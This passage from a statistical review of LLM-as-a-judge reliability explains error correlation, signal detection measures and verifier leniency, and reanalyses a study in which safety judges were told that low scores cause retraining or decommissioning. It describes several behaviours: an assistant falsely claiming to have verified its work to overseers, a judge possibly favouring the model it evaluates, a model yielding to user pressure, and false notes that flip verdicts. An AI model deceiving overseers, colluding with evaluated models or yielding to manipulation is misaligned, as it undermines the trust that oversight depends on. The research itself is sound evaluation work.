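On LLMBar, these predictions had a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that treated the votes as independent.

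A high correlation between runs is not a fault in itself, because it means the runs disagree less often. In this model, the probability that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), which is 9.6% at a correlation of 0.7 and 1.6% at 0.95. The Qwen3 verdicts were very repeatable, so a majority vote had almost no random error to remove.

### Panels of different judges

The main argument for using a panel of judges is that different models might make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the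 same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

The effective number of votes expresses the loss. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation ρ of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here.

Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges erred independently. Some of these "errors" may come from items on which people reasonably disagree. But on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456.

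Newer judges seem to share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data.

| Panel | Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
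| *SynthAVE*, models with several prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five small open-weight judges | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A higher effective number of votes does not guarantee a more accurate majority. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3% of pairs and the mixed panel on 91.5%, because its small judges made more mistakes. A panel can still be more accurate than any of its members, as in *SynthAVE*.

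A low correlation is not always reassuring either. When Hossain and colleagues simulated a subgroup of judges with a shared weakness, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority's verdicts became less reliable. They also simulated comparisons from real votes. In up to 28% of these, counting every vote as a separate observation produced a significant result that disappeared when they counted each item once.

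### Biases that every judge shares

The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) cites high agreement among three judges as evidence that their majority verdict is a stable measurement. That is reasonable, but a stable verdict can still be biased. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2025), LLM judges tend to recognise correct answers but also accept many incorrect ones. Ordinary voting doesn't correct this bias because the judges share it. The paper corrects for it by estimating its size on items with known answers.

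Combining judges works better when their biases point in different directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested groups of three judges and found that mixing models, prompts and rating scales reduced average bias more than mixing models alone. But all five LLM judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested turned against the better answer when it had an emotional tone or a fake citation. A panel of these five could agree both before and after such a cue was added, even though its verdict flipped. Researchers can only find this bias by comparing the panel's verdicts with and without the cue.

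### An open-weight judge as a stand-in

If a closed judge returns only text, a researcher could run an open-weight model on the same items and use its probabilities instead. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) did this for question answering. A second model's probabilities were better at identifying the first model's likely errors than the first model's own stated confidence, even when the second model was as weak as Llama 2 13B. This may be because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

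It may work less well for today's judges. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.07 between frontier judges and open-weight judges with up to 9 billion parameters, compared with 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies. A larger open-weight judge might be a better match, but the researcher would have to test that.

Using a stand-in to measure a hidden shift requires stronger assumptions. The cue must move both judges in the same direction, on roughly the same items and by amounts with a known relationship. If the closed judge reasons before answering, the stand-in's probability after a direct question may describe a different process. These assumptions can fail, as in tests by Lukassen and colleagues, where swapping the answers revealed a bias in every typed decision model but in none of the 2026 LLM judges.

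A researcher can check whether the stand-in matches the closed judge by giving both the same items with and without the fake citation. If the change in the stand-in's log-odds predicts the shift in the closed judge's verdicts on half of the items, the researcher can test that prediction on the other half. A match on citations would not justify using the stand-in to measure the effect of emotional tone.

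It is safer to use the stand-in only to choose the items. Pairs on which it is close to 50% are more likely to be close to 50% for the closed judge too, so a researcher can spend more of the expensive calls on them. The researcher still estimates the shift from the closed judge's verdicts, and none of those verdicts influenced the choice of items. A poor stand-in therefore wastes calls but doesn't bias the estimate for the chosen items.

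## Measuring a moved threshold from verdict counts

If a cue makes a judge reject fewer answers, the judge may have become more lenient or better at recognising good answers. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations using only verdict counts, provided the researcher already knows the correct verdict for each item.

### Discrimination and criterion

Suppose a judge reads one answer at a time and flags those it considers bad. Let H be the share of bad answers it flags and F the share of good answers it flags. F is also called the false-alarm rate. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is bad, and that the judge flags the answer when this evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c) are then

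d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. d′ is the distance between the average evidence for bad answers and for good ones, in standard deviations. c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means that the judge needs more evidence before it flags an answer, so it is more lenient.

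The table shows a judge whose false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 10%, and three possible reasons.

| Judge | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy with equal numbers of good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 85% |
| Better discrimination | 95.7% | 10% | 3.00 | −0.22 | 93% |
| More lenient | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 | 85% |
| Some of each | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |

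Neither the false-alarm rate nor accuracy is enough on its own to distinguish these cases. Accuracy is 85% both before and after the judge becomes more lenient.

Real models can show the same pattern. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models gave in when a user disputed their answer. GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to users who claimed authority 55.5% of the time when the user was right and 5.3% when the user was wrong. When users simply persisted, the rates were 82.8% and 21.3%. Estimated d′ was 1.72 in both cases, while c was 0.73 with authority and −0.07 with persistence. Persistence made the model more likely to give in, but apparently no better at distinguishing users who were right from those who were wrong.

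A researcher who looks at only one rate may choose a worse judge. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare answers that met the same requirements. The judge wrongly picked a winner 25.8% of the time, and a stricter prompt reduced this to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the stricter prompt lowered the share of correct picks from 94% to 50%, because the judge returned more ties.

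Equal shifts on the z scale look largest in percentage points near 50%, where the normal curve is highest:

| Starting rate | Rate after z falls by 0.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.2% | −11.8 points |
| 20% | 12.7% | −7.3 points |
| 5% | 2.6% | −2.4 points |
| 1% | 0.4% | −0.6 points |

A cue can therefore seem to affect one judge much more than another only because their false-alarm rates started in different places.

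### What the formulas assume

The labels must be correct. Suppose a judge has an H of 90% and an F of 10%, but one in ten of the answers labeled good is actually bad. The measured F is then 18%, which lowers d′ from 2.56 to 2.20 and makes an unbiased judge look strict, with a c of −0.18.

Statistics computed without labels cannot replace labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of required points. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free ones, so it did not reveal the judge's errors. The labels showed that the judge was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the missing points and rejecting only 0.1% of those present.

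The formulas also assume that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for good and bad answers. Let s be the standard deviation for good answers divided by that for bad ones. Raising the threshold by k standard deviations of the good answers raises c by (1 + s)k/2, but also changes d′ by (1 − s)k. With s = 0.6 and k = 0.5, for example, H could fall from 88.5% to 81.6% and F from 15.9% to 6.7%. d′ would rise from 2.2 to 2.4, although the judge is no better at telling the answers apart.

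Such differences in spread may be common. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions, using each answer's token probability as the evidence. Estimates of s were between 0.52 and 0.87 in all 42 conditions. These models were not judges, but the result is a warning against taking s = 1 for granted. A measure that allows for unequal spread is

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

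It stays the same when only the threshold moves. A researcher cannot estimate s from one pair of rates, but graded verdicts can provide several pairs.

Cacioli also found that changing the temperature changed the measured discrimination as well as the threshold. Conditions being compared should therefore use the same temperature.

The value of c has no absolute meaning. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, note that it depends on a benchmark's mix of items, so researchers should not compare it across benchmarks. The value of c also includes any preference the model has for a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, and then whether it was a mistake. For four models, apparent caution came mostly from a preference for answering "No". Comparing c with and without a cue on the same items avoids both problems, unless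 the cue changes the word preference.

z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers. If a judge flags every bad answer, the corrected H is 98.3% with 28 bad answers and 99.8% with 285, so d′ depends partly on sample size.

### An earlier audit makes verifiers more lenient

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, studied models that check mathematical solutions for errors. In practice, such a verifier often repairs the errors it finds and then checks another solution in the same conversation. They tested whether having audited and repaired one solution changes how a model audits the next.

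The solutions came from ProcessBench, where people marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that every step was right. The main test used 465 correct solutions, so every reported error was a false alarm. H was measured on a separate set of 929 flawed solutions. The three verifiers were Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B, with reasoning switched off. Each was tested with five wordings of the instructions, giving 15 combinations of verifier and wording.

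The verifiers judged each solution eight times at temperature 0.7. Mazaheri and Mazaheri chose to sample because temperature 0 would hide shifts of a few points in each item's propensity.

The control condition replaced the earlier audit and repair with filler of about the same length, in which the verifier restated another problem in its own words. Compared with this filler, the audit and repair lowered the false alarm rate in all 15 combinations, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The filler had little effect on two of the verifiers and slightly raised the false alarm rate of the third.

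With the main wording, the effect was 8.8 points for Ministral-3-14B and 4.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. But Ministral's false-alarm rate was much closer to 50% than Qwen's, and its shift on the z scale was only about 1.6 times as large.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri calculated c and d′ by comparing the verifiers with and without the earlier audit, and did not use the filler condition. The criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of these changes remained significant, but none of the changes in d′ did. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's rates for the main wording.

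| Verifier | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | +0.03 | +0.16 |

Because the errors in z(H) and z(F) are independent, the standard error of a change in d′ is exactly twice that of a change in c, so a change in d′ must be twice as large to be significant. Thirteen of the 15 changes in d′ were positive, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri do not claim that discrimination stayed the same.

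Unequal spread could also explain those small gains. In the median combination, c changed 1.85 times as much as d′. Moving the threshold without changing discrimination would produce this ratio if s were about 0.57, which would mean that flawed solutions vary more than correct ones in how wrong they look to the verifier. The study did not measure s.

The evidence for a threshold move is clearer with reasoning switched on. In that test, c rose by 0.087 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.058 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while d′ changed by no more than 0.01 for either model. The 95% intervals for the d′ changes include values of nearly 0.1 in either direction.

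Greater leniency helped in the main experiment. One author read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and found that 41 were plainly wrong, eight were defensible under a stricter standard and one probably reflected a labelling error. Average accuracy on correct and flawed solutions rose in all 15 combinations, although only six of the gains remained significant after correction. It did not rise with reasoning on, when false-alarm rates started at only about 6%.

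Earlier audits that had found and repaired a real error made Ministral more lenient by another 4.1 to 5.9 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri present this as evidence against the claim in AMEL that judges drift towards their earlier verdicts. But AMEL's scores imply fewer "no" verdicts even after a history of mostly "no", so the two experiments may agree.

The finding may not apply to all verifiers. Mazaheri and Mazaheri chose models whose false-alarm rate changed when they were given direct hints about strictness, and excluded two Gemma models whose rate did not change. On one of the excluded models, the earlier audit raised the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points. The study included no closed models.

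### A detailed account can make overseers stricter

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the opposite direction. Five LLM overseers checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements and customer reviews. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that violated a single requirement. The researchers varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, from no account to a step-by-step description of its checks. For the wrong recommendations, the most elaborate account falsely claimed that the assistant had verified the violated requirement.

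The study covered 4,551 judgments. The table combines all five overseers in the condition where the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

| Account of the work | Accuracy | Errors rejected (H) | Correct work rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
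| Detailed, with a claimed verification | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The accounts caused the overseers to reject more correct work. The effect was largest for Qwen3-Next 80B, whose false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed little. At least when the overseers could see the review that revealed the error, the accounts did not cause them to miss errors.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the criterion moved but discrimination did not. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the values of c and d′ are less reliable because H is close to 100%. In the table, H rises from 98.6% to 100%, a difference of about four missed errors in 285. After the correction for extreme rates, those four errors account for more than half of the change in c and keep d′ from falling. Errors that were harder to detect would have given better estimates of c and d′.

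Part of the overseer's strictness came from how the researchers displayed the evidence. About 60% of false alarms included the complaint that a review's restaurant could not be identified. Adding restaurant names eliminated this complaint and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. False alarms still rose with more detailed accounts, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next 80B. That model's stated confidence did not help identify false alarms, since it averaged 94.4 for correct work the model rejected and 94.9 for correct work it accepted.

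The account in this study described the answer under review, while the earlier audit in the verifier study concerned a different problem. That difference may explain why the effects went in opposite directions, but text about the current answer can also make judges more lenient. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question and an answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. Ordinary explanations raised c by 0.39 to 0.45 in the convention used here (the paper reverses the sign), with no clear change in d′. The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 to 13.8 percentage points, but their accuracy fell by less than two points because they also accepted more correct answers.

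An explanation from a different item instead made all 14 judges stricter. Perhaps judges become more lenient when a text gives specific reasons for the answer, and stricter when they cannot connect its claims to the evidence. This would fit both studies, although neither tested it directly.

### Choosing items near the threshold

A small shift is easiest to detect on items where the judge is undecided. If a cue moves the log-odds by a small amount Δ, the earlier formula for the number of runs per condition becomes approximately

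2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (Δ² × p(1 − p))

With Δ = 0.3, this gives about 700 verdicts at a propensity of 50%, 1,940 at 90% and 17,600 at 99%. The verdicts can come from one item or many similar ones.

Chauvin and colleagues use an extreme form of this idea in B3IT, the method they used to detect changes to the models behind APIs. B3IT needs only the first token of each output and relies on prompts whose top tokens tie, which they call border inputs.

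For two tokens whose logits differ by ℓ, the information that one call gives about a small change in ℓ is

p(1 − p) / T²

where T is the temperature and p is the probability of the first token at that temperature. If the tokens are tied, p is always 50%, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes each call 100 times as informative. If the logits differ by 1, the same step makes each call about 40 times less informative, because the judge nearly always returns the same token. As the temperature approaches zero, the information grows without limit for a tie and vanishes otherwise.

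B3IT works in three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one first token. On most of the commercial APIs tested, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests.
2. Send each of five border inputs 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. Later, send each of them three more times and compare the new tokens with the recorded ones. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one token disappears.

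Three calls are too few for a reliable test on one prompt. If two tokens are equally likely and the model hasn't changed, all three calls still return the same token 25% of the time. B3IT therefore averages the difference over five prompts before deciding whether the model has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open-weight models that they had altered by training them further, removing weights or adding noise. B3IT separated changed from unchanged models with an AUROC of 0.90 when hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT performed nearly as well as a method that uses logprobs. Its AUROC was 0.87 even after a single step of further training.

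A researcher can run B3IT alongside a bias test to check whether the judge has changed, if the API accepts a temperature near zero. Using exact ties to test the cue itself is riskier, because even a harmless edit to the prompt may break them, so the test would need neutral controls and many items. It is better to use pairs that the judge decides each way in 30% to 70% of sampled runs.

Items that are borderline for one judge may not be borderline for another. A prompt that was a border input on one API was more likely to be one on another API serving the same model (odds ratio 2.40), but hardly more likely to be one on an API serving a different model (1.07). However, these prompts were meaningless fragments, and judges may agree more often about which real answers are close in quality.

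### Graded scores

A graded score can show a shift that a pass/fail verdict doesn't. Suppose a judge's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and answers above 0 pass. If a cue moves every score 50% farther from the cutoff, the mean becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation becomes 1.5, but the pass rate stays at 69%. If answers above 1 receive a top grade, the share of top grades rises from 31% to 43%.

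In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) proves that a third grade always reveals such a stretch if the scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs stay fixed. In simulations based on a real judge's scores, a test with 1,024 answers detected a stretch of this size at least 96.5% of the time. If a bias raises the scores on all criteria the way better answers would, no finer scale can distinguish it from real improvement.

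A scale with more grades also helps measure an ordinary shift, in which all scores move in the same direction. If the shift is slight, a pass/fail verdict carries 64% of the information in the exact score when half of the answers pass, 34% when 90% pass and 7% when 99% pass. Extra grades therefore help most when nearly every answer passes, as long as the judge gives different grades to the answers that pass.

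Cai and colleagues used four grades, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", which let them show that explanations affected even confident verdicts. A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had first graded definitely incorrect when a plausible explanation was added, and 10% when empty filler text was added.

Grades can also provide the several pairs of H and F needed to estimate s. On a five-point scale, the researcher first counts only a grade of 1 as a flag, then 1 or 2, and so on. Each rule gives one pair. The researcher plots the pairs with z(F) on the horizontal axis and z(H) on the vertical, then fits a line whose slope estimates s.

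But judges often use only a small part of the scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge using a five-point scale gave the top score 78.9% of the time. A longer scale does not necessarily solve this. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two gpt-oss judges spread their scores across a ten-point scale, while two Qwen judges gave most answers scores near 10. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the strongest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on a scale from 0 to 10.

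The scale also affects the result. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing the scale's range, format or sign moved scores by about a tenth of the scale and put one text in five into a different category. Researchers should therefore use a pilot study to choose a scale on which the judge uses several values, then keep that scale in every condition.

Averaging repeated scores gives more information than taking the most common one. If a cue changes a judge's scores from 80% fours and 20% fives to 60% fours and 40% fives, the most common score is still 4, but the average rises from 4.2 to 4.4.

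### Why borderline items overstate the average effect

Under the threshold model, the same shift in log-odds changes verdicts most on close items. AMEL likewise found a stronger effect on items where the judge was uncertain. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items have a propensity of 50% and the rest have one of 99%. A cue that lowers the log-odds by 0.3 on every item lowers the propensity by 7.4 points on the borderline items and 0.3 points on the others. The average is

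0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 1.0 point

so a test that used only borderline items would overstate the average effect about sevenfold.

The researcher can estimate a cue's average effect across the benchmark by dividing a random sample of items into close and confident ones, testing some of each, and weighting each group's result by its share of the sample. Converting the result for close items into a log-odds shift and applying it to the rest is less reliable, because a cue may move the log-odds by different amounts on different items. Confident items also need testing because some cues flip the verdicts even on those, as an emotional tone did in the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues.

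## A test case: judges told what their verdicts will cause

A company that uses an LLM judge might tell it what its verdicts are for, such as deciding whether the judged model stays in service. Gupta and colleagues tested whether this information changes the verdicts, using only the judges' text output. They found mostly small shifts and concluded that they could not measure changes in confidence. Their appendix gives nearly all of the underlying rates, so readers can recalculate the results.

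### The experiment

The judges labelled answers SAFE or UNSAFE. The questions came from HarmBench and WildGuard, two sets of harmful or adversarial requests, and from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. There were 1,520 answers of four types, which stayed the same throughout:

- Correct answers are helpful and safe.
- Incorrect answers are subtly harmful or misleading, such as an account of dangerous chemical reactions without safety advice.
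- Refusals decline to help.
- Jailbroken answers are openly harmful.

The baseline system prompt, which precedes the question, described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three prompts also stated a consequence of the judge's verdicts.

| Prompt | Added consequence | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Models with consistently low scores must undergo retraining | More lenient |
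| Decommissioning | Models with consistently low safety scores go out of service permanently | Even more lenient |
| Deployment | Models with consistently high safety scores go to millions of users | Stricter |

The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that reasons before it answers (called the R1 judge below). Each judged every answer once with each prompt, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

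The largest drop that Gupta and colleagues highlight came from the R1 judge, which called 33.1% of HarmBench's incorrect answers unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with the deployment prompt. A keyword search found no mention of the stakes in the judge's reasoning. Gupta and colleagues conclude that telling judges the stakes makes them more lenient, especially on ambiguous answers, and that reading a judge's reasoning will not reveal this effect.

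### Recounting the results

A cell is one combination of judge, benchmark, answer type and prompt. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of UNSAFE verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of the 72 HarmBench and WildGuard cells. Their tables give 56:

| Benchmark | Fewer UNSAFE verdicts | No change | More UNSAFE verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
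| Both | 46 | 10 | 16 |

The two missing cells hardly matter, but the significance test has a more serious problem: it counts "no change" as leniency. Six of the ten unchanged cells contain refusals that Qwen never called unsafe at baseline, so the rate could not fall. Without the unchanged cells, 30 of 33 HarmBench cells moved towards leniency, but only 16 of 29 WildGuard cells did. If both directions were equally likely, at least 16 of 29 would move towards leniency about 36% of the time. The cells are also not independent. Three cells share each baseline rate, so one unusually strict baseline run would make all three look lenient.

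The count also leaves out MT-Bench, where UNSAFE verdicts became less common in 13 cells and more common in 14. Nearly all of the large increases were for refusals. With the decommissioning prompt, DeepSeek-V3 called 66.3% of refusals unsafe, up from 55.0%. Refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful but hardly dangerous, so the judges may have been rating quality rather than safety.

The R1 judge's MT-Bench results are nearly useless. Its cells contain 9 to 13 verdicts instead of 80, and two answer types are missing. A fall from 70% to 40% in one cell is a change of about three answers. Across all benchmarks, the tables account for 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts it should have given with the three added consequences, although Gupta and colleagues report extracting a verdict from every response.

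The table of average shifts also has errors. Its averages should cover both HarmBench and WildGuard, but the Qwen row matches HarmBench alone. Most of the other averages differ from those in the appendix. All shifts below are in percentage points.

| Judge | Prompt | Reported average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Retraining | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Decommissioning | −3.0 | −1.2 |
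| Qwen2.5-72B | Deployment | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| R1 judge | Retraining | −3.1 | −2.6 |
| R1 judge | Decommissioning | −2.2 | −1.7 |
| R1 judge | Deployment | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Retraining | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Decommissioning | −2.6 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Deployment | −3.5 | −2.4 |

All nine averages are still negative, but their mean shrinks from −2.9 to −1.6. Most of what remains comes from HarmBench, where the mean is −2.7, compared with −0.5 on WildGuard.

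Gupta and colleagues call the leniency under the deployment prompt a paradox, because they expected a judge to be more careful when millions of users were at stake. But a judge that favours the model it is evaluating would be lenient in all three conditions, because a SAFE verdict both protects the model from retraining and helps it get deployed.

### Are ambiguous answers more susceptible?

The incorrect answers had the largest shifts in percentage points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that judges are least confident about these answers, so context can tip the balance. But the incorrect answers also started closest to 50%, where the same movement of a threshold changes the most verdicts. Qwen's HarmBench results with the retraining prompt look very different on the z scale from signal detection theory:

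| Answer type | UNSAFE verdicts | Change in points | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 96.0% → 94.7% | −1.3 | −0.13 |
| Incorrect | 38.7% → 32.7% | −6.0 | −0.16 |
| Correct | 10.0% → 7.3% | −2.7 | −0.17 |

The same thing happens in the HarmBench averages over all three judges and all three prompts. The incorrect answers moved by 5.9 percentage points, almost three times as much as the jailbroken answers (2.2) or the correct ones (2.0). In z, the shifts are 0.16, 0.14 and 0.13.

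The data are too imprecise to show that the three types are equally susceptible. Qwen's change on jailbroken answers is a net difference of two verdicts out of 150. Even if every flip in the table went towards SAFE, the standard errors of the three z shifts would be about 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08, and flips in both directions would make them larger. Still, a single threshold shift explains the pattern about as well as a special weakness on ambiguous answers does. If jailbroken answers are treated as bad and correct answers as good, Qwen's criterion c rises by 0.15 and its d′ by only 0.04.

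### How uncertain the largest shift is

The R1 judge's drop of 9.8 points corresponds to about 15 of 150 answers. Its standard error depends on how many verdicts flipped in each direction, which the tables do not give. In the best case, where nearly all flips went towards SAFE, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the 95% interval runs from −15 to −5. In the worst case, where the two sets of verdicts are independent, the standard error is about 5.2 points and the interval runs from −20 to about 0.

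The estimate is probably also too large, because it is the biggest drop among 72 cells. On the same answers, this judge's drop was 7.1 points with the retraining prompt and 2.3 with the decommissioning prompt. On WildGuard's incorrect answers, the deployment prompt made the judge 2.4 points stricter.

Gupta and colleagues give McNemar tests for what they describe as the five largest shifts, all towards leniency, but DeepSeek-V3's 11.3-point shift towards strictness on MT-Bench refusals is larger than four of them. On MT-Bench's incorrect answers, the deployment prompt reduced DeepSeek-V3's UNSAFE verdicts from 59 to 49 out of 80, for which Gupta and colleagues report p < 0.001. A two-sided test cannot give a p-value that low here. The lowest possible value, if exactly ten verdicts flipped, all in the same direction, is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

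### What else could have moved the verdicts

The experiment did not measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 ran at temperature 0, which does not guarantee identical verdicts, and the R1 judge ran at 0.6, where some verdicts would change even with the same prompt.

The experiment also had no control prompt with a neutral added sentence. Each of the three prompts added a paragraph that began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" in capitals, while the baseline added nothing. The judges may have reacted to the extra text or its official tone, which would also explain why all three prompts had similar effects. Small changes to a prompt can push verdicts either way. Weng and colleagues found that the irrelevant notes made three judges stricter, while a policy that listed the conditions for a safe verdict first made three judges more lenient.

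The judges may not have been the same in every condition. Gupta and colleagues sent their requests through OpenRouter, in batches grouped by prompt and judge. According to OpenRouter's *provider routing* page, the service by default picks a hosting company at random for each request, favoring those with good prices, speed and reliability. An older version of the page also lists spreading requests across companies as the default. These companies may run the same open-weight model at different numerical precision, which can change its answers. Gupta and colleagues do not report choosing a single company, so the baseline and retraining batches may have gone to different mixtures of companies.

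### A suspicious zero

The claim that the R1 judge never mentioned the stakes would be important if true, because it would mean that a cue can affect a verdict without appearing in the reasoning that leads to it. The R1 judge reasons before giving its verdict, whereas in *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues asked for explanations afterward.

Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning for words and phrases such as "retrain", "permanently", "production", "consequence" and "my score". This search can miss paraphrases such as "a harsh verdict could hurt this model". It should also produce false alarms, because a judge assessing harmful answers has ordinary reasons to write about drug production or legal consequences. Yet it found no match in 4,560 judgments. If one reasoning text in 500 contained a listed word by chance, the probability of finding none would be about 1 in 9,000.

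One possible explanation is that the program searched empty or incomplete text, since some APIs return reasoning separately from the answer. The paper does not settle this. A simple check would be to count the non-empty reasoning texts and search them for a word that should be common, such as "harmful". A person could then read a random sample from each condition without knowing which prompt the judge had received.

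### The missing logits

All three of Gupta and colleagues' judges have open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and read the logits. The team may also have been able to request logprobs from the API, since OpenRouter's *Parameters* documents a setting for them. A host that lacks a setting may silently ignore it, so a researcher should restrict the request to hosts that support all its settings.

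Logprobs would have been particularly useful for Qwen and DeepSeek-V3. The prompt asked for the verdict first, then a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason. The probability of UNSAFE on the first line would therefore have measured these judges' propensity to answer UNSAFE, with no earlier reasoning to distort it.

Without logprobs, their temperature-0 verdicts are not enough to determine the size of the hidden shift. If Qwen's log-odds of UNSAFE are normally distributed across the incorrect answers, the retraining prompt lowered them by 0.16 standard deviations. A 90% chance of an UNSAFE verdict at temperature 1 would then fall to 88.5% if the standard deviation is 1, or to 83% if it is 4. Both cases produce the same flips at temperature 0.

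The R1 judge reasons before giving its verdict, so logits at the verdict would probably have added little. But its verdicts were sampled at temperature 0.6, so the measured verdict shifts already include some of the hidden shifts that Gupta and colleagues considered unmeasurable.

### What survives

The shift on HarmBench is probably real. It averaged −2.7 points for Qwen, −2.9 for the R1 judge and −2.4 for DeepSeek-V3. If 10% of each judge's verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated, run-to-run variation would give the overall average of −2.7 a standard error of about 0.6 points, including the effect of the shared baseline. On the same assumption, the WildGuard average of −0.5 is smaller than its standard error. This calculation does not cover differences between hosts, which could have shifted a whole batch.

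Something about the longer prompts probably made the judges call fewer HarmBench answers unsafe, but the experiment cannot show that the stakes were responsible. It also does not show that the judges got worse. Gupta and colleagues describe the incorrect answers as ambiguous, so a SAFE verdict on one of them is not clearly a mistake, and Qwen also raised fewer false alarms on correct answers.

### How an expert's opinion compares

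Cues that tell the judge what to conclude have much larger effects. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown and colleagues tested a false expert note, which flipped 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's across five datasets. On database tasks, it flipped 36 of Qwen3-235B's 47 correct verdicts. These rates are not directly comparable with a net shift over all answers, because Brown and colleagues counted only initially correct verdicts and the note always contradicted them.

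They also tested which features of a note matter. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read failed attempts at a task and marked which of seven or nine error types each contained. They measured a note's effect as the share of previously unmarked types that the judge marked after reading it.

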